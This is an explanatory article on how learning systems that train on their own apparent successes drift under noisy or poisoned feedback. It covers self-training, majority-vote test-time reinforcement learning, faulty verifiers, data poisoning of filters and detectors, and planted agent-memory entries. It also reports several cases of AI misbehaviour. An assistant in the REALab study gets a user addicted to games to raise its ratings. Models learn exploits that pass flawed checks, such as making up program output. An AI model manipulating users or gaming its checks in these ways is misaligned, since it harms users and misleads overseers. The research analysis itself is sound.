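# How learning systems that update on past successes drift under corrupted feedback

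## What does it mean to learn from past successes, and how can the feedback be corrupted?

Machine-learning systems often keep learning after their initial training, and many learn mainly from results that seem to have gone well. A spam filter retrains on the mail it delivered. A face-recognition lock updates its stored image of the owner after each accepted login. Developers train a language model on those of its own answers that passed a check. We can call this success-filtered learning, meaning that the system updates only or mainly on outcomes it counts as successful.

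Learning from past successes is appealing because apparent successes accumulate automatically during use, whereas accurate labels require a person to look at each case. But the system needs some test of which outcomes were successes, and when a wrong outcome passes that test, the system trains on the error. Feedback is corrupted when it differs, by accident or by design, from what an accurate judge of the outcome would have given. If enough corrupted feedback enters the updates, the model drifts, meaning that it gradually moves away from what accurate feedback would have taught it. Each step can make the next error of the same sort more likely to pass the test.

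### The loop in four steps

1. The system acts or makes a prediction.
2. An acceptance rule, the test that decides whether an outcome counts as a success, judges the result.
3. Accepted outcomes enter the update. The system discards the rest or gives them little weight.
4. The updated system produces the next outcomes, and in many designs it also helps to judge them.

Let x be an input, y the system's output and θ the model's current parameters. An acceptance rule A(x, y) gives the same result for the same input and output, regardless of what the system has learned since. If the rule is instead A(x, y; θ), it depends on the parameters, so a bad update changes the rule along with the model.

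Suppose an ordinary mail filter computes a spam score from the words in each message and delivers everything that scores below 50. Its owner first trained it on a few thousand messages she had sorted by hand. Since then it has retrained every night on the mail it delivered, treating any message she did not report as legitimate. One evening a fraudulent message about an unpaid customs fee scores 48 because its wording resembles a real courier notice, so the filter delivers it. The owner ignores the message without reporting it, so it enters that night's training set with the label "legitimate", and afterwards "customs" and "fee" count a little less towards spam.

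The next day, a message arrives with the same phrases and a request for card details. Yesterday's filter would have scored it at 55 and blocked it, but the retrained one scores it at 47 and lets it through. Nobody reports it, so the filter begins to treat the words about card details as harmless too. Nobody has changed the program or the messages that the owner sorted at the start. One report from her on the first evening would have interrupted the process, but nothing in the loop prompts her to make one. The filter also can't learn from the genuine notices it blocks by mistake, because blocked messages never enter the training set.

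### Who or what judges success

How such a loop behaves depends mostly on the judge at step two. The least expensive judge is the model itself. In self-training, a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were true. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the usual procedure: train a classifier on the labelled examples, use it to label part of the unlabelled pool, add those examples to the training set, train a new classifier on the enlarged set, and repeat until no unlabelled examples remain. Developers commonly keep only the labels in which the model has high confidence. A version for language models instead samples many answers to the same question and rewards the most common one.

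An outside verifier is a program, another model or a person that judges whether an output is correct. A typical example is a test suite for newly written code. Unlike the learner's own confidence, a verifier's judgments do not change merely because the learner has updated. But verifiers sometimes pass wrong outputs, called false positives, and a learner that trains on everything that passes will train on those too.

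Security systems often judge new data by its resemblance to data they have already accepted. *Decision directed estimation/detection of repetitive signals* (Eisenstein, 1972) describes an early form of this approach, which finds a repeating signal of unknown shape in noise. It compares each new observation with its current estimate of the shape, updates the estimate with good matches and discards poor ones. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) analyses a simple anomaly detector that works similarly. The detector draws a sphere around the average of past data, treats everything inside as normal, and retrains only on points it has classed as normal. Retraining only on these points is meant to keep arbitrary data out of the training set. It excludes anything far from the sphere, but a point just inside the edge is accepted and pulls the centre towards itself.

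Even though a user stands outside the model, the user's approval may not be independent of it, because the model's earlier actions can change what the user wants. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated environment in which a learning agent can interfere with its own feedback. Its running example is an automated personal assistant. If the assistant gets its user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise, though the user may give them sincerely.

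Finally, the judgement can be one made earlier and stored in a record. AI agents, language models that plan and use tools over many steps, often keep an experience memory, a store of past tasks and solutions that they retrieve and imitate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting (evaluating its own outcomes) and learning (updating its policy or memory). This is the same four-step loop, but the whole update can be a new entry in the store, with the model's parameters left unchanged. If someone plants an entry there, the agent can retrieve and imitate it without it ever having been judged.

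Real systems combine these ways of judging success. The mail filter used its own score to decide whether to deliver a message and treated its owner's silence as confirmation, but that silence carried very little information.

### Training once and learning online

If a developer trains a model once on a fixed dataset, a corrupted example does its damage once, and people can inspect the data beforehand. In online learning, training continues as data arrive. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study the extreme case, a detector that updates after every data point. The mail filter, which is retrained nightly, falls between the two.

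Training a system only once relies on the assumption of stationarity, which means that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Barreno and colleagues (2006) explain that online learning weakens this assumption so that the learner can adapt to long-term change, but this also gives an adversary a chance to shape the change. They add that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

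Drift, though, depends less on how often a system updates than on where its data come from. A company that releases a new model only once a year still creates a feedback loop if it trains each model on outputs that the previous one produced and selected. There may be no such loop in a system that updates every second, if its labels come from a careful outside source.

### Noise, systematic error and adversaries

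Kumar and colleagues describe corrupted feedback precisely. At each step, the learner should receive the true feedback value d, but it actually receives c(s, k, d). Here c is a corruption function, s is the state of the world, including the state of whoever gives the feedback, and k is the question the learner asked. When c returns d, the feedback is accurate. Because c depends on s, and the learner's actions change s, the learner can affect how corrupt its feedback is. Hardware failure, biased information and deliberate manipulation all fit this description, but their effects on a learner differ considerably.

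The owner of the mail filter sometimes clicks the wrong button, about as often in favour of a message as against it. With enough data, such random errors largely cancel out if the learner's labels come from outside, but they may not if the labels come from its own decisions. Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, examined a radio-style receiver that decides which of two signals has arrived and estimates how common each signal is from the frequency of its own decisions. A run of chance mistakes in favour of one signal makes that signal seem more common, which tilts the next decisions towards it. The estimate can go all the way to 0 or 1, which they called a runaway. In their analysis, a runaway has a positive probability in every case, and it is certain once the signal is weak enough relative to the noise. At even moderate signal strength,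 however, it is quite improbable, so a receiver that decides reasonably well usually keeps chance errors from building up.

Systematic error biases feedback in one direction, and it can arise without anyone intending it. If people rarely report fraudulent mail that looks official, the filter learns every night that such mail is legitimate, and a larger sample only reinforces the error.

An adversary chooses errors based on the learner's current state. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data or feedback from which a system learns. It is often done by spoofing, which means presenting a false signal as if it came from a genuine source. The attacker often needs no access to the stored data. Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker who can add training data but cannot change what is already there, since anyone can send mail or network traffic and the learner adds it to the training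 set automatically. They also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, following an old rule of cryptography that a defence must not depend on keeping its workings secret.

That assumption can overstate the danger in a given case. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) are similarly cautious in *The security of machine learning*, but they list limits on real attackers, who may control only a fraction of the data and may be unable to influence labels that people assign by hand. Still, average performance is a poor guide here, because when a developer changes the acceptance rule, an adversary, unlike noise, adapts by looking for whatever the new rule lets through.

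### Drift and concept drift

When the world changes, the correct answer can change too, and the model should change with it. This change in the correct answer is usually called concept drift, an unfortunate name because it is almost the opposite of the harmful drift described so far, in which the model changes even though the correct answer has stayed the same or changed in a different way.

Suppose the owner of the mail filter starts ordering goods from abroad. She wants the real customs notices that arrive, so a good filter lowers the weight of "customs" and "fee", just as the filter with corrupted feedback did. The accepted mail and the changes in the scores look much the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an independent reference, meaning evidence about success that neither the learner's updates nor the suspected source of corruption can influence. Here, the courier's own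 record of her parcels could serve as that reference.

If a system in a changing environment stops updating, it only exchanges one failure for another. Kloft and Laskov point out that network traffic varies with the time of day and that a computer's normal behaviour depends on which applications it is running, so a detector that stopped updating would soon raise alarms about ordinary use. A mail filter that stopped updating would likewise keep blocking the customs notices.

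Their detector also shows why a halfway solution is hard to find. It keeps a running average c of the data, and a new point x moves the average to

c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

where n is the number of points in the average. If the detector remembers everything, n keeps growing. After a million points, one more moves the average by a millionth of the distance between them, and an attacker gets almost nowhere with it. Neither does a legitimate change. If the detector keeps n fixed and lets old data go, each new point retains its influence, and that goes for false points as much as for true ones. Barreno and colleagues put the general trade-off in similar terms in 2006: the more a learner relies on prior knowledge, the less it can adapt to the data, and the more it takes from the data, the more exposed it is to attack.

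### Early history

Self-training goes back at least to the 1960s. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect an unknown pattern in noise. With a teacher to correct it, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder found that when the machine learns from its own output instead, it no longer converges to that optimum but performs almost as well in any practical case. The review *Decision making via semi-supervised machine learning techniques* (2016) places work by Fralick in 1967 and Agrawala in 1970 in the same line of research. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) credits the term "pseudo-label" to Lee and colleagues in 2013.

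Language researchers took up the idea because text is plentiful but annotating it is slow. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used it to separate the meanings of ambiguous words. For "plant", the procedure began with 7,538 uses of the word and labelled only those near "life" or "manufacturing", about 2 per cent. It then trained a classifier on these examples, used it to label the rest, added the examples above a probability threshold to the training set, and repeated the cycle. Because a word tends to keep one meaning throughout a document, other uses in the same text could overturn a wrong label, a safeguard that many later systems lack.

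Without such a check, the errors could take over. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) discusses programs that grow word lists from a few starting examples. The programs find the contexts in which the examples typically appear, use those contexts to find new words, and then use the new words to find more contexts. A list of women's first names can turn into a list of flowers once it has picked up Iris and Rose, even though both are correct entries and no one has tampered with anything. Researchers in the field already called this semantic drift.

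Security researchers came to the subject from the side of the attacker. The 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. An attack is causative if it alters training through the training data, and exploratory if it leaves training alone and searches for mistakes that the system already makes. It violates integrity if harmful input gets through as harmless, and availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. It may also be targeted at one particular input or indiscriminate, with many degrees in between. The 2010 paper illustrated the scheme with attacks on a spam filter:

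| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Mis-train the filter so that a later spam campaign passes | Mis-train the filter so that it blocks ordinary mail |
| Exploratory | Disguise spam until the existing filter lets it through | Swamp an inbox with replies to mail sent in its owner's name |

Deliberately induced drift belongs in the causative row, but the 2010 analysis assumes that the learner can obtain the true labels of its training data, for instance because people label the data by hand. A filter that trains on whatever it delivered has no way to obtain true labels. Its labels come from its acceptance rule, so an attacker who gets a message past the rule also determines that message's label.

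## Why does a system that grades itself grow surer of its mistakes?

A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels doesn't need an attacker to go wrong. Take an image classifier with a few thousand labelled photographs and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. In the procedure that Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested, training goes like this:

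1. The network trains on the labelled photographs alone for ten passes.
2. It gives every unlabelled photograph a set of probabilities, such as 0.6 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.1 horse.
3. These probabilities become the photograph's pseudo-label, and the network trains on both kinds of photograph together.
4. After each pass the newest predictions replace the old pseudo-labels, and training continues for several hundred passes.

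Suppose the photograph with a probability of 0.6 for dog actually shows a cat. Training towards the pseudo-label would change little on its own, because the pseudo-label is only the network's earlier output. But the procedure also includes a term that favours concentrated probabilities, because vague pseudo-labels give weak guidance. The label may be 0.7 dog on the next pass and 0.9 some passes later. Simpler versions round the leading class up to 1 straight away. Either way, confidence rises for whichever class was ahead, whether or not it is correct.

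Arazo and colleagues call this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels "confirmation bias", and they add that a network in this state tends to resist later change. The first of the two remedies they tried was mixup, an existing technique that trains on blends of two examples. With a random number δ between 0 and 1, the blended image is x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ and its label is y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂, so an image that is 70 per cent dog and 30 per cent truck gets a label in the same proportions. This discourages extreme confidence. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, mixup lowered the error rate from 11.40 to 7.16 per cent with 4,000 true labels.

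With only 500 true labels, mixup alone left the error at 32.10 per cent. Each training step used a batch of 100 images, of which on average only one had a true label, so the network's own guesses served as labels for the other 99. The second remedy was to put a minimum number of truly labelled images into every batch, repeating the same few as often as necessary. With both remedies and some standard safeguards against overfitting, plain pseudo-labelling outperformed more elaborate methods of its day. The tests were easy in one respect, though, because every class was equally common and the procedure used that fact to penalise a network that began to put everything into one class. Designers of systems in use rarely know in advance how common each correct answer will be.

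Malware detection is a harder setting because malware authors keep changing their programs, and a detector has to keep learning to follow this concept drift. The self-updating detector DroidEvolver learned from pseudo-labels so that it would not need true labels for new programs. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) re-tested it after removing sources of bias from the original experiments, and found that its performance soon began to fall as the model's own updates poisoned it. They traced the decline to flaws in how DroidEvolver generated pseudo-labels and used them in updates. They built a more robust version and still considered pseudo-labels promising, provided that only high-quality ones enter the updates.

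### Learning from a majority vote

A language model doesn't choose from a fixed list of classes, but many mathematics and multiple-choice questions have short final answers that a program can compare. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used this to train models on questions without an answer key. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, a deployed model learns by agreeing with its own majority answer:

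1. The model samples m answers to the same question, each with its own line of reasoning. Zuo and colleagues used 64.
2. A program extracts the final answers and counts them. The most common one becomes the pseudo-label, even if it has less than half the votes.
3. Every sampled answer that matches the pseudo-label receives a reward of 1, and every other answer receives 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so. The next round samples from the updated model.

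The reward for answer yᵢ is R(yᵢ) = 1 if yᵢ = ŷ and 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the majority answer. Training updates the parameters θ by θ ← θ + η∇E[R], where η is the step size.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote at step 2 discards a good deal of information. A vote of 17 to 16 produces the same pseudo-label as a vote of 33 to 0. A systematic error can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer, so a large majority may mean only that the error is common.

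### The threshold

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways the vote can be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the chance p that a single sampled answer is right is below 1/2, the model's most probable answer is wrong. They call this population-majority bias. The vote can also be wrong by chance, because the majority in a small sample may differ from the answer the model would give most often in the long run. They call this finite-rollout variation, where a rollout is one sampled answer.

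Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sample's majority differs from that answer. The probability U of a wrong pseudo-label is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

The error U equals V when p is above 1/2 and 1 − V when p is below 1/2. For m independent samples, V is at most exp(−2m(p − 1/2)²), which shrinks exponentially as m grows. More samples therefore move U towards 0 when p is above 1/2 and towards 1 when p is below it.

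The bound is loose for small samples, but with two answers the exact probabilities are easy to compute:

| Chance p that one answer is right | Majority of 33 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.52 | 59% | 90% |
| 0.48 | 41% | 10% |
| 0.40 | 12% | under 0.1% |

When a model has a 40 per cent chance of answering a question correctly (p = 0.40), a majority vote over 33 answers is right only 12 per cent of the time. Voting makes a weak model less accurate on such a question, and taking more samples makes the label more likely to be wrong.

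The same numbers give the direction of learning. Let q be the probability that the majority is right. If it is right, the expected reward is p, and raising the log-odds of the right answer by a small amount increases that reward at the rate p(1 − p). If the majority is wrong, the expected reward is 1 − p, and the same change lowers it at the same rate. On average, then, one update that follows the gradient of the reward changes the log-odds of the right answer by

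η p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

With 33 samples, the last factor is about +0.18 at p = 0.52 and −0.18 at p = 0.48. On average, a model that is right 52 per cent of the time therefore improves and one that is right 48 per cent of the time gets worse, although their accuracy differs by only four percentage points. An answer with a small lead tends to extend it, whether that answer is right or wrong. The effect is stronger further from the threshold, with the factor at about +0.76 for p = 0.60 and −0.76 for p = 0.40.

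A model just above the threshold is also at risk. At p = 0.52 the vote picks the wrong answer in 41 per cent of rounds, and a large enough update after one of them can carry p below 1/2, where further updates lower it on average. One unlucky sample then causes a lasting bias, much as in the runaway radio receiver of Davisson and Schwartz. Wang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this drift between rounds, because it holds the model fixed within each update.

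Real questions usually have more than two possible answers, so the threshold of 1/2 no longer applies. The right answer only has to be more common than the most common wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong answers, the vote will usually pick the right one, even though most of the model's attempts are wrong. But *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 sampled answers share the same mistake, 10 are correct and 4 are wrong in other ways. The vote rewards the 18 wrong answers and discourages the 10 correct ones, so the next sample is likely to contain even fewer correct answers.

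### Agreement without accuracy

Wang and colleagues recorded a full collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on the 30 questions of AIME25, the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition. Nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples that agreed with the majority rose steadily towards one, while accuracy fell to zero. The model would have appeared to be learning to anyone who tracked only the agreement.

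That run shows the mechanism clearly, but the model had little accuracy to lose, because it had answered only 0.8 per cent of the samples correctly before training. The same model lost far more on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, although nobody had chosen the 1,351 questions in that part to mislead the models tested. Learning from the majority vote lowered its accuracy from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the accuracy of a larger model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 72.4 to 76.1 per cent.

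Shen and colleagues report a model that became much more accurate but also surer of its mistakes. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 12.42 to 49.45 per cent after training by majority vote on 40 questions from another American competition, AMC23. At least one of 32 sampled answers was right on 50 per cent of the questions, almost the same as the accuracy of a single answer. The model therefore got half the questions right nearly every time and failed all 32 attempts at the rest. When the same model was trained with the true answers, it produced at least one correct answer on 95 per cent of the questions, so majority voting had removed correct answers that the model could still have given.

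In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed methods that reward agreement between samples and methods that reward the model's confidence directly. They concluded that both kinds sharpen the answer distribution the model starts with, which helps when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such method, and when it collapsed depended more on what the model already knew than on engineering choices.

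They also found that training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong, and they recommend test-time training on such sets as a safe use. But AIME25 has only 30 questions, and majority-vote training on it collapsed for two of the five models that Wang and colleagues tried. The experiments differ in models and training details, so they don't show what makes a small set safe, though small size alone does not seem to be enough.

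### Why it often works anyway

More than one research group has found large gains from majority voting. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME questions without using the correct answers. Five of the six models in their main comparison at least doubled their scores on that test, and the sixth, Qwen3-8B, rose from 26.9 to 46.7 per cent. Training on one set of questions also improved performance on others, and trained models scored higher than a majority vote of the original model would have. A few scores fell. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

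Wang and colleagues, who set out to study the method's failures, mostly confirm this. In their runs, with five models and six benchmarks, majority-vote training raised accuracy above the original model's in 23 of 30 cases, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. RENT, a method that rewards the model's confidence directly, collapsed in 11 of the same 30. Comparing several attempts is evidently a better test than asking the model how certain it is. However, the models were small and open, and the benchmarks were mostly competition mathematics, where answers are short and easy to compare. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores rose even under spurious rewards, so a higher score doesn't prove that the pseudo-labels were correct.

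A model can learn something useful from a wrong majority, partly because of what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". As Shen and colleagues describe it, an answer that is wrong in a different way from the majority fails to match it and so correctly receives a reward of 0. Suppose the most common answer among 32 samples is a mistake with 6 votes, 2 samples are correct, and the other 24 are scattered over different mistakes. Those 24 receive the correct reward, so 75 per cent of the rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong.

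This explains why the proportion of correct rewards can stay high, but training can still reinforce a mistake. Most of these experiments use an update rule called group relative policy optimisation, which subtracts the average reward for the same question from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction f of the answers receives a reward of 1, each of those answers gets the weight √((1 − f)/f). In the example, f is 6/32, so each of the 6 mistakes gets a weight of about +2.08, and each of the other 26 answers gets −0.48. The update therefore makes only a mistake more likely, and pushes down the 2 correct answers along with the 24 scattered errors.

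The protection also wears off if the leading mistake grows from 6 votes to 28, because few scattered errors remain to receive correct zeros and most of the rewards are wrong. In Shen and colleagues' example with 18 shared mistakes, only 4 of the 32 rewards are right. The overall accuracy of the rewards can hide this problem. When Shen and colleagues audited a training run on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, about 94 per cent of the rewards were correct at both the beginning and the end. But in the last stretch, 82 per cent of the incorrect rewards went to wrong answers, which strengthens mistakes.

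### Can a false majority be corrected?

Several remedies appeared in 2026. We can compare them using one case, the vote with 18 shared mistakes, 10 correct answers and 4 other errors.

In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each solution into a short program, which a computer then runs. A solution whose answer matches the program's result counts as verified and gets, say, five votes instead of one. Suppose 10 solutions are correct and 18 are wrong. If the check verifies 5 of the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, the correct answer wins by 30 votes to 18. If it also verifies 4 of the wrong solutions, the wrong ones win by 34 to 30. The remedy can therefore overturn a confident false majority, but only if the checks pass correct answers considerably more often than wrong ones.

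In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the method beat majority voting in all 15 comparisons, though some of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent, but only to 16.7 when the model wrote its own checking programs. Two other models kept most of their gains when they wrote their own. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.13 to 48.58 per cent, while checking with a logic solver raised it to 78.50.

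The checking model was correct only about 73 per cent of the time in the main Qwen experiment, so Liao and colleagues keep unverified answers and give verified ones extra votes. Discarding the unverified answers produced worse results. With a very weak checking model, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under plain voting. The approach also works only on tasks that a program can check.

Yan and colleagues instead let the system abstain. It rewards the leading answer only if that answer has at least 37.5 per cent of the votes and leads the second by more than 12.5 percentage points. This guards against giving a large weight to six scattered votes. The system also penalises answers that are both rare and generated with above-average uncertainty, since recognising some wrong answers is easier than identifying the right one. On AIME25, with 32 samples per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored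 26.9 per cent with this method and 16.8 per cent with plain voting. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B scored 8.4 per cent and 2.6 per cent respectively. With abstention but no penalties, the smaller model scored 1.2 per cent, below the 1.9 per cent it scored before training.

Abstention doesn't help with the vote of 18 to 10, however. The leading answer is wrong, but it has 56 per cent of the votes and a lead of 25 points, so it passes both tests and receives the reward. The rule can also be too strict. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, Qwen2.5-3B's answers were so scattered that the system often abstained. It ended at 29.5 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for plain voting. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to correct answers written in slightly different forms, which split the vote.

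Wang and colleagues use a softer version of the same idea. Their method learns from pairs of answers, one that matches the majority and one that doesn't. When the majority is narrow, it gives more weight to pairs that the current model already ranks in the intended order, which limits how far the update can move the model. The method matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of 30 cases. The small Qwen model scored 45.3 per cent on MMLU-Pro mathematics with this method, whereas plain voting had reduced its score to 10.9. But reweighting doesn't change the direction of the update. The model would still learn the mistake from the vote of 18 to 10, perhaps more slowly, and the small Qwen model collapsed on AIME25 under this method too. Wang and colleagues say that no method can generally detect a wrong but decisive majority without outside evidence.

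Shen and colleagues get some of that evidence from correct answers to other questions. They use these answers to train a separate model to judge solutions, giving the most weight to popular mistakes and to correct answers in the minority. They then freeze the judge so that the learner's later updates can't affect it. While the learner trains, the judge checks the most common answer, moves to the second if it rejects the first, and abstains if neither passes. In the vote of 18 to 10, it could therefore reward the correct minority answer. With the Llama model on AMC23, rewards for wrong answers fell from 14,571 to 1,085, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 samples rose from 50 to 75 per cent, even though the judge had been trained only on a different set of problems.

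Their method resembles that of Arazo and colleagues, who put a minimum number of true labels into every batch, but it takes its labels from other questions and uses them to train a judge. It adds fairly little training time, about 24 per cent in the main MATH-500 experiment, not counting the training of the judge. The judge learned from 124 questions with known answers, which most developers could obtain. It still made mistakes, and it repeatedly abstained on some questions, so the model kept its wrong answers to them.

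## What happens when an outside check passes wrong answers?

Freezing the judge, as Shen and colleagues did, stops the learner's updates from changing the test its answers must pass. But a frozen judge can still be wrong. Test suites miss bugs, and language models that grade answers approve some bad ones. The harm from these false positives depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce more of them.

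### The selection arithmetic

Suppose a model's outputs fall into a few types. Type i makes up a share pᵢ of the outputs and passes the check with probability aᵢ. The developers refit the model to the outputs that passed, and the new model produces each type in the proportion in which it appeared among them. The new share is

pᵢ′ = pᵢaᵢ/ā, where ā = Σ pⱼaⱼ

is the overall pass rate. Each round multiplies a type's share by its acceptance rate, and dividing by ā makes the shares add up to one again. After t rounds the ratio between types i and j is

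pᵢ(t)/pⱼ(t) = (pᵢ/pⱼ)(aᵢ/aⱼ)ᵗ.

The type with the highest acceptance rate therefore eventually dominates, however rare it was at the start and whether or not it is correct.

A hypothetical model gives correct answers half the time. The check passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 5 per cent of ordinary errors. One output in a thousand is an exploit, a wrong answer with some feature that gets it past the check 99 per cent of the time.

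| Rounds of refitting | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploit | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.0% |
| 30 | 96.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 90.3% |
| 50 | 81.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 91.7% |
| 66 | 48.1% | 0.0% | 51.9% | 94.7% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 98.7% |

The first rounds look like a triumph, and mostly they are one. Ordinary errors vanish and accuracy peaks at 99.7 per cent after round 3. From then on it falls, slowly for a long time and then fast, while the pass rate keeps rising. The pass rate can't fall in this model, because its value in the next round is

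ā′ = Σ pᵢaᵢ²/ā = ā + Var(a)/ā,

and the variance of the acceptance rates is never negative.

The exploit overtakes the correct answers once (0.99/0.90)ᵗ exceeds 0.5/0.001, which gives t = ln 500/ln 1.1 ≈ 65.2, so it happens in round 66. An exploit ten times rarer would need only 24 more rounds. Raising the check's acceptance rate for correct answers from 0.90 to 0.98 would delay the exploit much longer, to more than 600 rounds. An audit before training would hardly reveal the danger, because the check passes just 5.2 per cent of wrong answers on the original outputs. This figure approaches 99 per cent only because the wrong answers change during training.

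This calculation simplifies heavily. It assumes a fixed list of types, a constant acceptance rate for each, no fresh data, and a model that copies proportions exactly without generalising from one type to another. With finite samples, a rare exploit may disappear, since more than a third of 1,000-output batches from the original model would contain no exploit. Few developers refit a model 66 times, although reinforcement learning does make hundreds of smaller updates. The calculation therefore shows the direction of selection but gives little information about its speed in a real system.

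### Random errors

When the check errs at random, its mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. It passes wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻. No wrong answer is more likely to pass than any other, so the share of correct answers grows whenever their pass rate, 1 − ρ⁻, is higher than ρ⁺. If the check gives the wrong verdict 40 per cent of the time, correct answers pass at a rate of 0.6 and wrong ones at 0.4. The ratio of correct to wrong answers then grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy reaches 98 per cent after ten rounds, compared with one round under an exact check.

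*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This widely used method rewards the model's sampled answers based on a verifier's judgment rather than a majority vote. The paper measures the verifier's quality as J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are its two error rates. Random errors multiply the learning signal by J. The model learns more slowly when J is positive, changes in no consistent direction when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

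Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only a delay. Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi compare found that random errors, though the milder kind, caused lasting losses when training had a fixed length or a penalty for moving far from the original model.

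### Delay, plateau or collapse

To see what happens when errors follow a pattern, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted faults in a verifier that was otherwise perfect. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 256 sampled answers per step. Before training, the models got 20.6 and 16.2 per cent of answers right. Afterwards they scored as follows on 500 new questions:

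| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random faults mostly delayed learning, whereas accepting near misses made it plateau. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost all the answers to a question earned the same reward and the model had little left to learn from. Even the score at the plateau somewhat overstates what training added, because the untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3 per cent when it samples with less randomness.

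The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly did the sum properly, but those rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one of these models gave −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse, on average, a perfect verifier would have scored outputs containing a given phrase than the other answers to the same question. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of the original outputs, and rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly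 until its true reward was 0.02 out of 1. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of outputs. That phrase faded away, and the model reached a true reward of 0.89.

The planted faults behind that last result left correct answers alone, so correct answers passed every time and the exploit had no advantage over them. This is why the result seems to contradict the claim that rarity only delays the exploit's takeover. When two behaviours pass equally often, the selection arithmetic leaves their ratio unchanged. Which one becomes more common then depends on factors the arithmetic omits, above all how easy each behaviour is to learn, and writing a particular word is much easier than adding six-digit numbers.

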